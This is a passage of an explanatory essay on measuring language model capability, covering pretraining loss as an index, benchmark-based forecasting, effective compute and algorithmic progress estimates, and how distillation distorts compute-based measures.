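In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence that loss can serve as a single index. They compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training, and measured each one's loss on general text and on the correct answers to test questions. Among models trained on the same data, one curve related the two losses. Changing the model's size or the training settings had little or no effect on the curve. Even replacing the usual transformer design with Mamba, a very different kind of network,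 moved it only slightly.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Mamba's loss on the correct answers also fell as the curve predicted, even though its accuracy never rose above chance. Loss can therefore show progress on a task before accuracy does.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and concludes that such abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. To study loss instead of size, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) pretrained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text for *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*.

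On all 12 tests that Du and colleagues ran, models with the same loss got about the same score whatever their size. Scores on reading comprehension and common-sense tests improved from the start. Scores on four harder tests, of exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2. To check whether strict scoring explained this threshold on the exam questions, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that a model gave to the right option. That probability also began to climb at about 2.2, so strict scoring was not the whole explanation. The 2.2 threshold can't be applied to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how it is divided into tokens.

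Such results support the claim that one number can summarise and predict the abilities of models trained on the same data. They don't show that a single ability produces the scores, since a network that learned chemistry and grammar separately would also improve at both as it was trained on more of the same text.

### Why the training data matters

Loss is a weighted average, with weights that depend on the text used to measure it. Suppose one model has a loss of 1.5 on code and 2.5 on prose, and another has a loss of 2.0 on both. They tie on text that is half code and half prose. The first model has the lower loss if more than half of the text is code, and the second does if less than half is. The choice of text can therefore change which model ranks higher, as the choice of weights can in a capability index.

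Training data had by far the largest effect in experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. Models trained on different collections of web pages and other text followed clearly different curves, so models with the same general loss had different losses on test questions. Even removing duplicate documents from one collection moved its curve a little.

The text used to measure loss can change which training data looks better. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. They plotted the models' scores on CoQA, a question-answering test, against their loss. RedPajama seemed the better training data for CoQA when they measured loss on text from C4, but C4 seemed better when they measured it on computer code.

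The same study reports that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of 46 tasks (39%) in an earlier experiment, which is the best-known figure against forecasting performance from loss. On the other 28 tasks, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated widely or showed no trend.

That figure understates the link between loss and ability. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if its scores followed nearly a straight line after a simple transformation of loss. The four-option exam in the table above would fail this standard, although loss determines its accuracy exactly. Trends can also be missed when the models tested are too similar. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group of models with similar losses but did in another group whose losses varied more. Small changes to a test matter too. CommonsenseQA scores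 rose and fell in one experiment but improved steadily in another, which used more answer choices and differed in other details. The 39% is still a fair warning about forecasting, because a forecaster who has seen only the flat part of a curve will struggle to predict the rest.

Models with the same loss can differ in ability even when they are trained on the same data. Liu, Xie and colleagues (*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, 2022) trained models on artificial text, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. Once models had almost reached that loss, further training no longer lowered it but still improved their results on other tasks. Larger models also did better on these tasks than smaller ones with nearly the same loss. The better models tended to be "flatter", meaning small changes to their parameters raised their loss less.

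Those models were near a limit that Liu and colleagues did not expect anyone to reach soon on real text, so the finding may have little bearing on ordinary training. But exceptions do occur in ordinary training. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports that a network of 64 wide layers had a significantly lower training loss than one of 256 narrow layers but did slightly worse on other tasks. Loss may therefore rank two closely matched designs in the wrong order.

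### What post-training changes

Post-training can greatly change a model's abilities, but it doesn't change the loss recorded at the end of pretraining. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), post-training raised the scores of SmolLM3, a small open model, from 58.4% to 82.8% on mathematical reasoning and from 49.6% to 70.5% on following instructions. Some of that gain may come from practice on similar questions, because the developers included training material for both tests.

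Loss could still predict how models rank after post-training, provided that they all receive the same kind. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this with chess, where they could control every stage:

1. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games.
2. They trained the models on worked lines of play, so that they would write out possible continuations before choosing a move.
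3. They gave models of four sizes reinforcement learning on puzzles, with a reward only if every move in the solution was right.

Models with lower pretraining loss almost always solved more puzzles after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and puzzle score was −0.93 with the smallest amount of reinforcement learning and −0.99 with the largest. Loss predicted puzzle scores less accurately before reinforcement learning.

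But loss did not capture everything that mattered. Shen and colleagues summarised their results with the law

$$R = f(L) + g(N, T)\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

R is the share of puzzles that a model solves at its first attempt, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The first part, the share solved at C_ref, depends only on pretraining loss. The second part is the gain from each tenfold increase in C, which depends on the model's size, N, and especially on the number of tokens it saw in pretraining, T. For example, if two models with the same loss both solve 50% of the puzzles at C_ref, but one gains 4 points per tenfold increase and the other gains 8, they will solve 54% and 58% when C is ten times C_ref.

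A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics. This evidence is weaker because all 14 checkpoints came from one main training run, in which loss fell as the amount of training data grew. Neither experiment reproduced competition between companies that use their own post-training methods.

Choosing the model with the lowest loss can also be a mistake. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that pulls a network's parameters towards zero during training. One version of a model finished pretraining with a loss of 2.61, and two versions with more weight decay finished at 2.62 and 2.71. After further training on reasoning tasks, the two with higher loss did noticeably better. Across the whole study, though, lower loss tended to go with better results.

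When post-training methods differ, the relation between pretraining and performance depends on the task. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used pretraining compute instead of loss because they were comparing thousands of models from many developers. For each level of compute, they estimated a practical ceiling, the score that only the best 2% of post-trained models exceed. On four of six benchmarks, a ceiling fitted to models from one period still fit models from the next period well. On competition mathematics, the ceiling kept rising, mainly for models with the most compute.

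They also estimated ceilings for models with 13 billion parameters at the beginning and end of their data, which run from 2022 to 2026.

| Benchmark | Ceiling at the beginning | Ceiling at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest problems in MATH | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro, mostly a test of knowledge | 15% | 52% |

Post-training produced only part of this rise, because developers also used more and better pretraining data. But Zhang and colleagues found that before post-training, models were already close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro and far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. Knowledge seems to come mostly from pretraining, so a measure of pretraining should predict knowledge better than reasoning.

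Inference compute further weakens the relation between pretraining loss and capability. A model may solve more problems when it works longer on each one, even though its pretraining loss is the same. For this reason, Ellis-Mohr and colleagues argue for studying task accuracy directly.

### Forecasting from other test scores

Because losses from different training data are hard to compare, forecasters who study many companies' models need another index. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, built one from benchmark scores. Their method has four steps:

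1. They collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. A family is a set of models of different sizes built in much the same way, such as Llama 2.
2. They calculated the principal components of the scores. The first accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. The first was a general average, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming.
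3. They related the components to training compute within each family. The first rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with an R-squared above 0.9. Families differed in how much capability they got from the same compute.
4. They fitted an S-shaped curve from the three components to the score on a new task, using weaker models, and extended it to stronger ones.

For their standard test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models that had used no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, then predicted the scores of 30 that had used more. The forecasts were good for several abilities that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, and much better than forecasts based on training compute. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024, and the predictions held up on 20 later models that they collected by September, including the far larger Llama 3.1 405B.

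They then used weaker models' results to predict how well stronger models would work as agents, taking many actions in a row. The forecasts were accurate for GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one set of agent tasks and for GPT-4 on another. This covers only two models, but the test was demanding because the forecasts relied on ordinary question-and-answer and programming benchmarks. Programming scores weighed heavily in the forecasts, which suggests that a general average would have left out useful information.

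When Zhang and colleagues pooled models from all families, three components captured about 95% of the variance, but only the first, general component clearly rose with compute. More compute seems to raise mainly that component, while a model's particular strengths depend more on how its developers train it. Kearns objects that components fit the benchmarks they come from too closely. Kearns predicted tasks left out of the fit more accurately with a statistical model that treated size, ability and measurement error separately.

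Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues compared several possible indices on 38 models in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). They fitted each index to earlier models and used it to predict later models' scores on six benchmarks. When they computed the first principal component, they left out the benchmark being predicted.

| Index used to predict a benchmark score | Typical error, in percentage points |
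|---|---|
| First principal component of the other benchmarks | 6.8 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 8.0 |
| Training compute | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

A general index therefore carried real information about tests that had played no part in it, and more than training compute did.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast the performance of AI agents by predicting Arena ratings from release dates and then agent scores from the ratings. They expected the best systems to fix 87% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified by January 2026. The actual best score was a little lower. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about the best score at the time.

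Pimpale and colleagues forecast that a model with only simple tools would repair 54% of the bugs, but results depend heavily on the tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired about 33% with the simple tools that Pimpale and colleagues gave it and 62% with the best public set-up, though its pretraining loss was the same in both cases.

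## What is effective compute, and is it one number?

Effective compute is a model's training compute multiplied by a factor for how much more efficiently its methods use compute than older ones. If a new method reaches a given score with a tenth of the compute, a model trained with that method on 10²⁴ FLOP has an effective compute of 10²⁵ FLOP. Effective compute can put models of different dates and designs on one scale only if the factor is about the same for every task and every amount of compute, which is often not the case.

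### How researchers measure the gain from a method

The factor is the method's compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used it as a "common currency" for comparing improvements that had raised scores on different tests. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model with the old method and test it.
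2. Train another model with the new method and the same amount of compute, and give it the same test.
3. Estimate how much compute the old method would need to match the second model's score.
4. Divide that amount by the compute that each of the two models used.

Researchers seldom train the larger old-style model, so the third step often relies on an assumed curve. For example, a better method for training a program that checks mathematical solutions raised a score by 8 percentage points. Other results suggested that 200 times as much compute would have raised it by 20 points. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, a gain of 8 points is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much compute.

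Each gain applies to one test. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on a benchmark doesn't make a method as useful overall as five times the compute. Extra compute tends to help with most tasks, while learning to use a calculator helps with only a few.

### One method with a single multiplier and one without

Suppose a score rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute, and a new method adds 10 points at every scale.

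| Training compute (FLOP) | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 20 | 30 |
| 10²³ | 30 | 40 |
| 10²⁴ | 40 | 50 |
| 10²⁵ | 50 | 60 |

The old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to score 40, and the new one needs 10²³. To score 50, they need 10²⁵ and 10²⁴. The new method needs a tenth of the compute at both scores. If other tests show the same pattern, the single factor of 10 fully describes the new method's effect.

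Now suppose another new method adds 20 points in coding but nothing in writing.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Coding, old method | Coding, new method | Writing, either method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 10²³ | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| 10²⁴ | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 10²⁵ | 50 | 70 | 50 |

A model trained by the new method with 10²³ FLOP scores 50 in coding, a score the old method needs a hundred times as much compute to reach. In writing it scores 30, the same as a model trained by the old method with equal compute. Its effective compute is therefore 10²⁵ FLOP for coding and 10²³ for writing. Averaging the two on a log scale gives 10²⁴, a multiplier of 10 over the compute actually used. This predicts a score of 40 on both tests, which is wrong by 10 points on each. The average also depends on how the tests are weighted. If coding counts for 75%, the multiplier is about 32.

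Real methods can be just as uneven. Google made its Minerva models by further training the language model PaLM on carefully cleaned scientific and mathematical text. Davidson and colleagues estimated that this improved performance as much as a 1,700-fold increase in training compute would on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only as much as a 5-fold increase would on GSM8k, a set of easier problems. They thought some of their highest estimates were implausible and attributed them to the curve they had assumed. Comparing the models directly is safer and also shows a large difference. The smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM on MATH, although PaLM had used 67 times as much compute, so the gain there was more than 67-fold. A similar comparison on GSM8k put the gain below 9-fold.

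OpenAI's InstructGPT, which learned from human demonstrations and ratings, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions but little or none on many standard language tests. The 3,900 figure overstates the method's benefit because it is based on the kind of human preference that the training aimed to satisfy.

Some improvements have no multiplier. One research team connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment so it could carry out chemical syntheses. A language model without equipment can't do this however much compute its developer uses, so the third step of the calculation can't be completed.

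### The estimate of a 22,000-fold gain

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) measured the progress of the whole field. They took the scaling law that relates a model's loss to its parameters and training data, and replaced both quantities with "effective" versions that grow by a fixed percentage each year, so that a billion parameters count for more in a newer model. They fitted this law to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months).

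Halving at about this rate from 2014 to 2023 would amount to a 22,000-fold gain. Developers also increased the compute they used about a million-fold, which would make effective compute 22 billion times larger in nine years. Ho and colleagues were wary of this extrapolation because they had not directly observed even a 10,000-fold gain between any two models, and because they expected some methods to work better at one scale than another.

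Their analysis assumed one rate of progress for all their test texts. A version with a separate rate for each collection of text predicted held-out results almost exactly as well, so they kept the single rate because it was easier to interpret. This is only modest support for a common multiplier, because every test measured the same skill, predicting text, and so the result doesn't show whether coding and writing share a multiplier.

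### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a modern system to measure how much it contributes. In a small Transformer, the largest gains came from a better way to keep the network's internal signals in a steady range (1.87 times) and a better procedure for adjusting its parameters (1.67 times).

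The measured gains came to less than 10-fold, even including the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older network design that reads text one token at a time. Adding published estimates for improvements that Gundlach and colleagues did not test would raise the total to about 76-fold, still nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

The gains also did not multiply as the definition of effective compute assumes. Multiplied together, the separate gains would make the modern Transformer 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this is because parts of a system are adapted to each other. A modern car with a Ford Model T engine may run worse than the Model T did, which makes the modern engine look more important than it was. Multiplying published gains may therefore overstate effective compute.

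To explain the missing gains, they trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes. The Transformer's 7.9-fold advantage was for reaching a loss of 5.3. It grew to 29-fold for a loss of 4.4, which takes more compute to reach. Better methods had made the curve steeper as well as moving it, whereas in the first worked example they only moved it.

For each design, the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks in proportion to a power of compute. The exponent was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal gives the Transformer's advantage at any amount of compute C:

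$$\text{gain}(C) = \text{constant} \times C^{\,0.093/0.067 \,-\, 1} \approx \text{constant} \times C^{\,0.39}$$

Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. If the exponents were equal, C would be raised to the power of zero, so the advantage would be the same at every scale.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers would bring a 352-fold gain. A better rule for dividing compute between a model's size and its training data would bring a 3.7-fold gain, and everything else 2.6-fold. Together these multiply to about 3,360, roughly a seventh of the earlier estimate. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the combined gain may be only about 20-fold, so the same decade of inventions would have helped developers with a lot of compute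 far more than those with little.

The total is uncertain because the experiments were small and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. The final runs took three days on eight GPUs, with models of at most 29 million parameters. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% and kept the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also note that few researchers have studied how best to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the difference. But the increase from 7.9 to 29 lies within the range they tested, so the case against a single multiplier does not depend on the extrapolation.

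### Progress against which baseline?

When gains depend on scale, the yearly rate of progress depends on which old method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers trained with more compute each year. All use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. Their gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their gain over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2, a growth rate of zero.

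*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical in which developers switched to Transformers in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold as models became larger, the usual method would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms after 2018, even though nobody had improved them.

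The figure of zero may be too low because it assumes that a mixture of experts doubles efficiency at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies that estimate gains of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰, and both found that the gain grows with compute. Forethought also mentions a study in which removing poor-quality training text helped at small scales but did harm with enough compute. Since some gains grow with scale and others shrink, a multiplier from a small experiment may be too high or too low for a large model.

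### How fast methods improve each year

Epoch AI's original work on combining benchmarks, the Rosetta Stone paper of 2025, also estimated yearly progress, using capability scores instead of loss. Ho and colleagues assumed that a model's capability score is

$$\text{capability} = k \ln(\text{compute}) + b$$

where k is what extra compute adds and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within a generation share methods and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b had risen by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Among the models with the best methods for their date, whether or not they were the most capable, the factor was about 9.

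The yearly factor of 6 could be anywhere from 1 to 50, mostly because k is uncertain. It was 0.20 for LLaMA 2 but 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, and using 0.12 alone would put yearly progress at about 20-fold. If that difference is real, LLaMA 3.1's advantage over LLaMA 2 shrinks as compute grows, whereas the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases. Each generation had only four models, too few to tell whether the difference is real, and Ho and colleagues assumed for simplicity that gains do not depend on scale.

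In 2026, Anson Ho reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI and found estimates of yearly progress in pretraining that ranged from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Some come from picking a level of capability and tracking how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. These estimates can be badly wrong when they rely on few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 240 million-fold in a year.

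Other estimates, including Ho's own from 2024, come from fitting a statistical model to many systems and assuming that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill pointed out that this assumption is false and could greatly distort the result. For example, if the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the estimated effect of one may include some of the effect of the other.

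Ho's best guess, counting all kinds of training, is that efficiency improves 10-fold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Over three years, the best guess compounds to 1,000-fold and the range to between 8- and 125,000-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2- to 6-fold a year, based on an earlier study, and reports that the compute used for the largest models has grown about 5-fold a year. Together, these rates would increase effective compute 10- to 30-fold a year.

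| Source | How it measures performance | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining loss, extrapolated to large models | 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability score from many benchmarks | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI's review | Personal judgement, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 |

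The ranges are not strictly comparable. For example, the first reflects only the 25% change in the exponents, and the second uses newer data than the original paper. The central figures also measure different things, so more than one could be right even though they disagree.

### Better data and post-training

A 10-fold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that changes in network design could explain so much, since the two designs are fairly similar. The review's main explanation, besides gains that grow with scale, is better training data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for whatever improvement remains after subtracting the effect of compute.

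*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested this with small models. Patel and Han combined training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on the combinations, and gave the models ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. With up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data brought a 12-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. They add that better recipes made very large training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments can't show.

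Their results partly support a common unit. Adding a fixed number of points for the recipe and another for the data accounted for 88% of the variation in test scores, so most improvements in one did not depend on the other. But the newest recipe and data together improved efficiency by only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying their separate gains would give 44-fold, which overstates the combined gain about threefold, as in the LSTM comparison.

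The choice of tests mattered too. The Pile, a varied collection that includes computer code, medical papers and legal opinions, did worse than an older and much smaller collection of web pages. Patel and Han think this is partly because their tests use ordinary web English, and much of the Pile's specialised text is irrelevant to that. They expect coding tests would have produced very different multipliers, as in the second worked example.

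Post-training is the largest gap in the yearly estimates because developers publish too little about how much compute they spend on it to establish a trend. The review cites one estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had a gain of about 10 on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. Long reasoning helps most on these kinds of problems, so the figure may not apply to other work. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one, complicates the measure further because the usual calculation leaves out the compute that went into the stronger model.

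Training cost can also be a misleading measure of progress. The February essay compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a small model that cost $73 to train and matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The essay attributes part of this roughly 600-fold difference to cheaper chips and the rest to better data, learning methods and engineering, though its split is a guess. The comparison still shows why analysts must avoid counting the same progress twice. If a company buys more chips, loses efficiency in connecting them and then restores that efficiency through better engineering, its compute already includes the extra chips. Also counting the restored efficiency as a gain in methods would inflate its effective compute.

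### When a rough common unit is good enough

A common multiplier can still be useful when most methods help with most tasks. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models and separated the progress that developers shared from the advantages of particular developers and models. Between about early 2023 and late 2024, shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and by 11 on the hardest problems in MATH. The two multipliers differ, but either would do for a rough account of the field's progress.

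Individual models varied much more. After allowing for compute, date and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient on MMLU-Pro as one at the 10th. On MATH, the ratio was 186. They suspect that some developers concentrated on mathematics. A multiplier for the whole field is therefore a poor guide to a particular model's efficiency, and a model's own multiplier, if measured on mathematics, may greatly overstate its advantage on other tasks.

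Large multipliers can also correspond to modest differences in performance. On MMLU-Pro, a tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by only about 2.2. The 7.5-fold shared gain therefore roughly doubled the odds, which would take a model from 50% to 67%. A 41-fold difference in efficiency corresponds to scoring 70% instead of 40%. These are real improvements, but a user would notice a much smaller difference than "41 times" suggests.

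How much an error matters depends on the question. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) studies how developers with little compute catch up with the leaders, using a single rate for improvements in methods and data. Its results would not change if gains grew with scale, and its long-run argument requires only that some progress remains shared across the field. A historian comparing models whose effective compute differs a thousandfold can also ignore the difference between multipliers of 7.5 and 11.

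A buyer choosing between two current models cannot rely on a single number for effective compute. If the models' effective compute differs only threefold, a method that helps one of them with coding but not with writing can reverse their ranking from one task to the other. A forecaster who wants to know what a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP will be able to do also needs more than a multiplier measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP. In both cases, it is better to report the gain for each kind of task and at several amounts of compute, always against the same baseline.

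## When does training compute misjudge a model?

Effective compute adjusts training compute to account for better methods, but training compute can still be a very poor measure of the capability of distilled models, specialised scientific models and models that reason at length. A distilled model gets much of its ability from another model's training. A protein model can be trained with as much compute as a chatbot but learn only about proteins. A model that reasons at length does much of its computation after training.

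### How distillation hides compute

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher", which is usually larger. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, illustrate this with a sentence about the beginning of a beautiful something. Their teacher, Google's language model BERT, gave high probabilities to "day" and "life" and lower ones to words such as "future" and "story". Ordinary training text supplies only the one word that the writer used. A teacher also shows which other words would have fitted, so the student learns more from each sentence. Its loss is

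$$\text{distillation loss} = -\sum_i t_i \ln s_i$$

where t is the teacher's probability for word i and s is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives "day" 50%, "life" 30% and "story" 20%. A student with the same three probabilities has a loss of 1.03, the lowest possible. A student that gives "day" 90% and the others 5% each has a loss of 1.55. If the text happened to say "day", ordinary training would favour the second student, with a loss of 0.11 against 0.69.

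DistilBERT has 66 million parameters, compared with 110 million for its teacher, BERT. It scored 77.0 on a collection of nine language tests, 97% of BERT's 79.5. Epoch AI says DistilBERT took 3% of BERT's training compute, but that figure may compare it with RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for much longer. Sanh and colleagues report about 720 GPU-hours for DistilBERT and about 24,600 for RoBERTa, a ratio that is also 3%.

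Most of DistilBERT's advantage over an ordinary small model came from its teacher, BERT. When Sanh and colleagues trained it without the teacher's probabilities, its average score fell by 3.0 points, whereas leaving out ordinary word prediction lowered the score by only 0.3. They had also initialized DistilBERT with every second layer of BERT, and starting from random values instead lowered the score by 3.7 points. DistilBERT's own training compute doesn't include the compute used to train BERT, which produced both the copied layers and the probabilities.

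Epoch AI counts three uses of compute in distillation: training the teacher, running it to produce outputs, and training the student. Policies usually count only the student's training. Counting all three would not measure capability well either. If a teacher took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and its student took 10²³, the student's total would slightly exceed the teacher's, even if the student did worse on every test.

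Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that distillation can cut training compute by up to about 10-fold, based on examples that range from 2.5-fold to 50-fold. The 2.5-fold figure comes from comparing distilled models with equally good models trained without a teacher. Other examples compare a distilled model with its teacher, which may still be the better model, so they can overstate the saving.

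### What survives distillation

A student can also learn from text its teacher wrote. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek used about 800,000 such examples to train six smaller models. The teacher, R1, is a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. The table compares it with three of its students and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not reason at length. AIME is a mathematics competition for high-school students, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

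| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The largest of these students keeps most of R1's ability on every test. The smallest is much more uneven. It solves three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, but it scores far below GPT-4o on the science questions, only about 9 points above the 25% expected from guessing.

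DeepSeek's choice of examples probably explains part of this unevenness. About half were mathematics and a quarter were code, while science and engineering made up just over 1%. Mathematical reasoning may also need few examples if the student model already has the background knowledge. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) cites s1-32B, a model that was trained on only 1,000 questions with worked reasoning and beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics.

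Factual knowledge seems harder to pass on through distillation than mathematical skill. Google trained its Gemma 3 models by distillation, and *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) compares them with the company's larger Gemini models. On the mathematics test MATH, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 89.0% and Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 91.8%. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, they scored 10.0% and 44.3%. Google did not name the teacher model, so Gemini 2.0 Pro is only a stand-in for it. The previous Gemma of the same size had scored 55.6% on MATH and 9.2% on SimpleQA, so mathematics improved greatly in one generation while factual recall barely changed.

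A small network may have too little capacity to store so many facts, with or without distillation. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of distillation by training the same 1-billion-parameter student with and without a teacher. When the student started from scratch, moderate distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall. When the student had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, distillation still improved reasoning, but the student recalled fewer facts than it did after ordinary training on the same text.

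He and colleagues traced the difference to the teacher's confidence:

1. They sorted factual questions into five groups by how sure the teacher was of the next word.
2. By the end of its first 4 trillion tokens, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the surest group and 5% in the least sure.
3. The facts it still had to learn were therefore mostly ones on which the teacher spread its probability over many answers.
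4. On the least certain facts, distillation pushed the student towards the right answer only about half as strongly as ordinary text did.

This loss is avoidable. In an experiment by He and colleagues, the student learned from a 7-billion-parameter teacher only where the teacher was confident, and from ordinary text everywhere else. Its reasoning scores were 71% higher than after ordinary training, and its factual recall was only 1 percentage point lower. After post-training, the gap in recall disappeared and its reasoning scores were still 32% higher. Network size may therefore explain more of Gemma's weakness than distillation does, though an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter student cannot settle that.

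Student models can also learn a teacher's style without learning what it knows. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), a student that gained new knowledge from a DeepSeek model improved on questions of every difficulty, including those it had almost never solved. A student that learned only patterns of reasoning improved on easier questions but often got worse at the hardest ones. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found that R1's students gave false answers much more often than ordinary chat models of the same sizes, though they may be guessing more often instead of knowing less.

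Small models have continued to improve. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* put Nanbeige4.3-33B first on its general index with 306 points and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B second with 303. The ranking doesn't show which models were trained with a teacher model, and a general score can't show whether they have the weak factual recall typical of student models. OpenAI's earlier gpt-oss-20b shows how uneven small models can be. Epoch AI found that it scored far higher than GPT-3 on the knowledge test MMLU, though both used about the same training compute. In OpenAI's figures, it matched the much stronger o3 on AIME 2025 when both could use tools (98.7% and 98.4%), but trailed it on graduate-level science (71.5% and 83.3%). Both AIME scores are so close to the maximum that they could hide a real difference in mathematical ability.

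Distillation clearly makes a model's own training compute an unreliable measure of its capability. It is weaker evidence against a single scale of capability, because testers can measure a student directly, and R1 and the three students in the table rank in the same order on all four tests. But a scale that relied heavily on mathematics would overrate the smallest student's knowledge.

### Models that know one field

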